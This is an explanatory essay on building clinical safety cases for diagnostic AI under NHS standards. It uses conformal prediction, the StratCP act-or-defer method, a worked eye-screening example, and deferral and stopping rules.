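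In England, two standards make a form of safety case compulsory. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes both as legally required, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The main documents are a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it, and a safety case report.

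According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a hospital has the right to see the manufacturer's report, including any precautions left to the hospital. For example, the manufacturer might make the eye programme responsible for using only the camera that was used in the test. The hospital must then assess the risks in its own setting.

These standards are older than most medical AI. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that their substance dates from 2018 and suits predictable software with fixed logic. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) finds no consistent way to record a model's transparency in the safety case or hazard log. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* opened both standards to public consultation until 11 September 2026.

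ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate each risk, reduce those that are too high, evaluate the remaining risk and keep collecting information after release. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so each manufacturer must set and justify its own criteria.

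Coverage supplies only part of an estimate of harm. Suppose the eye software wrongly clears one person a month, and one in ten of those people loses some sight before the next screening. About 1.2 people a year would then lose some sight. A coverage guarantee can help to limit the number of people wrongly cleared, but the one-in-ten risk and the severity of the loss have to come from medical studies.

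### Errors among the cases acted on

A hospital would naturally let software act when its prediction set contains a single diagnosis and ask a doctor to decide otherwise. Under this policy, fewer than 90% of the software's actions may be right even if its prediction sets have 90% coverage. Suppose that the sets include the right diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients, and that 600 patients get a single diagnosis while 400 get larger sets. If the larger sets all include the right diagnosis, the 100 misses are all among the single diagnoses, and the software is wrong in one in six of the cases it acts on.

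In general, if a share s of patients get singletons, coverage of 1 − α allows an error rate among them of up to α/s. For software with only two possible answers, the misses always concentrate in this way, because a set with both answers cannot be wrong. (Empty sets, if there are any, account for the other misses.)

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give an extreme example from drug discovery, where they searched for molecules active against HIV in a collection where only 3% were active. For each molecule, they built a set that contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive". At 90% coverage, about 80% of the molecules labelled "active" alone were inactive, and even at 99% coverage the figure was above 35%. Coverage of 90% allows the software to be wrong about 10% of all molecules, so even if it finds every active one, about 10 in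 every 13 on its shortlist could be inactive.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, apply the same objection to diagnosis. They cite Olsson and colleagues' proposal to send large prediction sets to a pathologist, which implicitly treats the small ones as reliable. The coverage theorem doesn't justify that trust, because patients selected by set size differ systematically from the calibration sample.

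### StratCP: acting on some patients and deferring the rest

StratCP is a method designed for this problem. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, from a research group at Harvard, describes two guarantees, one for patients on whom the software acts and one for those it defers. The method works on top of an existing model, without retraining it:

1. The hospital collects n labelled calibration cases. The model gives each one a leading diagnosis and a confidence score, and the hospital marks the diagnosis as right or wrong.
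2. For each new patient, the software counts the calibration cases that were wrong with at least as much confidence, and computes a conformal p-value:

   p = (1 + number of such cases) / (n + 1).

3. It sorts the p-values of all m patients in the batch from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and acts on the first k patients.
4. It gives every other patient a prediction set, with a threshold computed only from calibration cases that the same rule would have deferred.

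Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 100 new patients ranked by the software's confidence, and a 5% limit on errors. The software was wrong in 14 calibration cases where it was at least as confident as it is for the 40th patient, so that patient's p-value is (14 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.015. The patient passes because this is below the limit of 0.05 × 40/100, or 0.020. If nobody further down the list passes, the software acts on the top 40 patients. The p-value implies about 1.5 errors in 100 patients at this level of confidence or above, and 1.5 out of 40 is under 5%.

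The p-value is valid for the same reason that the coverage theorem holds. Each case with a wrong leading diagnosis gets a score equal to its confidence, and every other case gets zero. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 999 calibration cases, the patient's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The leading diagnosis can be wrong with a p-value of at most 0.015 only if that score ranks in the top 15, which has a probability of at most 1.5%.

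Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false positives when researchers run many statistical tests. Jin and Candès prove that, combined with conformal p-values, it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the patients acted on:

E[ errors among patients acted on / max(patients acted on, 1) ] ≤ α.

This requires each new patient to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, even given the other patients in the batch. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses the same p-values to select machine-written chest X-ray reports that are likely to agree with an expert's.

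The limit is an average over calibration samples and batches, and a batch in which the software acts on nobody counts as having no errors. If the software acts in only half of all batches, a 5% limit allows an average error rate of 10% in that half. Small calibration samples make batches with no action more likely. With 99 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 0.01, so under a 5% limit the software must act on either at least 20 patients in a batch of 100 or none.

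The strength of the guarantee also depends on batch size. If the software assesses patients one at a time, step 3 only requires p to be at most 5%. The guarantee then limits only the chance that the software acts on a patient and is wrong. If it acts on 20% of patients, a quarter of those actions could be wrong within this limit. Jin and Ren point out the same weakness in a related measure. The guarantee would therefore be much weaker for an emergency department that needs each answer immediately than for a laboratory that processes slides in large batches.

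Step 4 accounts for deferred patients being harder to diagnose than average. Suppose that sets for 1,000 patients have 95% coverage, so 50 are missed, and that the software acts on 400 easy cases and misses four of them. The other 46 misses fall among the 600 deferred patients, so their coverage is only about 92%. Jin and Ren restore the target by putting each calibration case in the new patient's place and rerunning the selection rule. They compute the threshold only from the cases that the rule would have deferred, because those are exchangeable with the deferred patient.

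StratCP can also use medical guidelines to decide which diagnoses to list together, so that a set contains, for example, neighbouring grades of a disease rather than two unrelated diagnoses. This does not change the coverage guarantee.

mims-harvard's *StratCP*, the project's code page, lists six tasks. Three use RETFound, a model for retinal photographs, and three use UNI, a model for microscope slides. The error limit was 5%:

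| Task | Data | Possible answers | Errors among patients acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye damage | APTOS-2019 | 5 | Within the limit |
| Glaucoma | Glaucoma Fundus | 3 | Within the limit |
| Eye condition | JSIEC | 39 | 4.8% of 119.2 patients; 4.0% of 97.5 with ordinary conformal sets |
| IDH mutation in brain tumours | TCGA and EBRAINS | 2 | 4.6%; 9.6% with ordinary conformal sets |
| Brain tumour type | EBRAINS | 30 | Within the limit |
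| Survival of at least 18 months | TCGA | A length of time | 4.6% of 36.6 patients; ordinary conformal sets selected only 2.1 patients |

StratCP's advantage over ordinary prediction sets depends on the task. For the 39 eye conditions, ordinary singletons already met the error limit, but StratCP acted on about 22% more patients. For the IDH mutation, which helps determine the type of brain tumour, ordinary singletons were wrong almost twice as often as the limit allowed. *Act or Defer* applies the method to predictions from health records, including predictions of pancreatic cancer, and reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

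Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing one common type of brain tumour from the slide alone saves about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per patient. They estimate savings of $12.5 million a year in the United States, which implies about 7,600 patients. If 5% of those diagnoses were wrong, a laboratory test might have corrected the error for about 380 people a year. A safety case would have to weigh those errors against the time and money saved, and prospective trials have yet to be done.

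StratCP also needs labelled calibration cases from the setting where a hospital will use it, so the hospital cannot adopt a threshold from results on stored collections from elsewhere.

### A safety case for excluding eye disease

Jin and Candès suggest that hospitals could use their method to filter out low-risk patients while limiting the share of high-risk patients among those removed. For a rare disease, this limit is too weak. If 1% of patients have the disease, a hospital could clear everyone and be wrong about only 1% of them. The eye programme therefore needs a limit on misses among people who have the disease.

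Suppose the programme photographs 5,000 people a month, and 1% of them, or 50, have sight-threatening damage. The software either clears a person or defers the photographs to a human grader. The programme allows it to clear at most 2% of these 50 people, which means it can miss at most one person a month on average.

The average guarantee for a single disease needs at least 1/0.02 − 1 = 49 calibration cases with the disease. The programme would collect these in about a month if graders read every photograph. With exactly 49, the software clears only people whose suspicion scores are below all 49. But for the one sample the programme has, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%, and a 5% chance that it is above 5.9%, or about three missed people a month.

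A test gives evidence about the software the programme will use. If the software clears none of 149 new patients with the disease, the programme can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. Collecting these cases takes about three months. Calibrating on 149 cases in the same way would give the same confidence, but without an independent check.

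Software calibrated on only 49 cases would probably fail the test. It passes only if the lowest suspicion score among all 198 people with the disease belongs to one of the 49 calibration cases, which has a probability of 49/198, or about 25%. Calibrating on 149 cases raises this to 50%. The developers can lower the threshold further, which defers more people, or use a larger test. In a test of 236 people with the disease, the software could miss one and the result would still support the claim.

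The miss rate is only one part of the case:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software clears at most 2% of people with the disease | No misses among 149 of them | Future patients and cameras resemble those in the test | A new camera or a different mix of patients |
| The test diagnoses are right | Two graders, an independent eye scan and a specialist for disagreements | The scan finds damage that graders miss | Damaged retinas labelled healthy |
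| Graders still find disease in deferred photographs | A trial with the programme's own graders | They work as carefully in daily use | Reliance on the software's score |
| Graders can read every deferred photograph on time | A month of normal work, with the software running but clearing nobody | The share deferred stays stable | More deferrals or fewer staff |

Wrong labels can hide misses completely. Suppose the test has no independent scan and graders overlook 5% of damaged retinas. If they find damage in 149 people, they will have labelled about eight others with damage as healthy. The same retinas may be hard for the software to classify, so it may clear all eight. If it flags the other 149, the test records no misses, although the software missed 8 of 157, or about 5%.

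The claim about graders matters because they may account for most misses. Without the software, graders who overlook 5% of cases would miss 2.5 of the 50 people with the disease each month. With the software, graders see 49 of the 50 and miss about 2.45, and the software misses one more, for a total of about 3.5. The programme has to justify that extra miss, for example by showing that graders overlook less when they have fewer photographs to read. If graders instead rely on the software's scores, as participants in the experiments often relied on misleading prediction sets, and overlook 10%, the total rises to almost six.

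### When there are too many deferrals

Deferring a patient is safe only if someone has time to look at the case. Suppose that each month the eye software clears 60% of the people without the disease, or 2,970 people, along with one person who has it, and defers 2,029 others. Graders who can read 2,500 sets of photographs a month can keep up. If a change of camera made the software less certain, so that it cleared only 40% of the people without the disease, deferrals would rise to about 3,019 and the backlog would grow by more than 500 people a month, some of whom need treatment.

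An increase of this kind has occurred in tests. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes software that accepts some skin images for automated triage and defers the rest or sends them for review. The share of cases it did not accept rose from 68% on images from the original source to 88% on another collection, PAD-UFES-20. For a clinic with 5,000 patients a month, that would be about 1,000 more cases to review each month.

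Accuracy on the accepted cases also fell, from 98% to 93%, even though the software deferred more cases. The clinic would have had both more work and more errors. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a rise in deferrals means the software is handling unfamiliar patients safely.

If the developers lower the threshold after a failed test, the 2% claim becomes easier to support, but the software clears fewer people and the workload rises. The programme should therefore decide before the test how large a workload it can accept. If no threshold meets both the miss limit and the workload limit, the model is not good enough for this use.

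### When use has to stop

The safety case should state in advance what would end automatic clearing, because staff who depend on the software will find reasons to continue. For the eye programme, reasonable rules would be to stop when:

- the clinic changes its camera, or the manufacturer changes the model, and nobody has repeated the test;
- the share of people cleared leaves the range seen in the trial month;
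- deferred photographs wait longer than the agreed time;
- four people whom the software cleared in one month turn out to have had the disease.

If the true miss rate is exactly 2%, four or more misses occur by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 10%, four or more occur in about 73% of months. But most people whom the software clears are not examined again until their next screening, so the fourth rule could trigger many months late.

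Graders could check a random tenth of the people cleared, or about 300 a month. If the miss rate were at the 2% limit, they would find one miss every ten months on average. At 10%, they would find one every two months, and the software would have cleared about ten people with the disease in that time. Because the audit is so slow, the programme also needs the other three rules, which respond to changes it can see within days. An unusual share of people cleared is a good reason to have graders read everything until someone finds the cause, though it does not prove that the miss rate has risen.

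Stopping also requires enough staff. Without the software, graders have to read photographs of 5,000 people a month. A programme that has cut its grading capacity to 2,500 can't stop without creating a large backlog, so its managers will be tempted to keep using software they no longer trust. The safety case needs a plan for the missing capacity, such as a contract with another grading centre, and should name the person who can order the stop.

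### Does a theorem lend false authority?

Critics could object that a theorem makes a weak safety case look strong. A hospital manager who reads "mathematically guaranteed" may not ask whether local patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and may be unable to judge the answer. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives this objection some support. It studies software that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs, with a guarantee on the share of vessel it misses. Across three public collections, from three cameras and three populations, the preprint finds that exchangeability fails in a way that matters for safety, and that the failure is silent because the guaranteed figure stays the same when the camera changes.

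A checklist can give false reassurance too. Eniolade scored his five kidney models on eight criteria for readiness, each worth up to two points. On the Boston data, the models scored 2 to 4 out of 16, far short of passing. Every model got two points automatically because the code was public. By the published figures, the only other points went to four models for giving single answers to at least 70% of patients, although about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. The low totals were right, but this criterion gave points for single answers whether or not they were correct. A safety case would have required an argument that giving single answers to a high share of patients makes them safer, and the coverage results contradict any such argument.

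A well-made safety case addresses this objection by supporting its main claim with more than the theorem. It lists exchangeability as a separate claim with its own evidence, and states what would defeat it. A reviewer can then challenge the assumption without understanding the proof, for example by asking whether the clinic has bought a new camera. In the eye programme, the 2% claim rests on 149 test cases and does not depend on the theorem. The theorem alone would leave a 37% chance that the software in use exceeds the limit, even if every assumption held.

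This reply is convincing only if someone reads the safety case critically. A manufacturer has an interest in presenting the guarantee prominently and the assumption in small print, and a hospital may see only a summary. One safeguard is to write the condition into the claim: "the software clears at most 2% of people with the disease, on this camera, in this population, until the next test." The theorem then has the more modest role of justifying the threshold. After a change of camera, the programme can still use it to work out how many new cases it needs to reset the threshold and how cautious the new threshold has to be.
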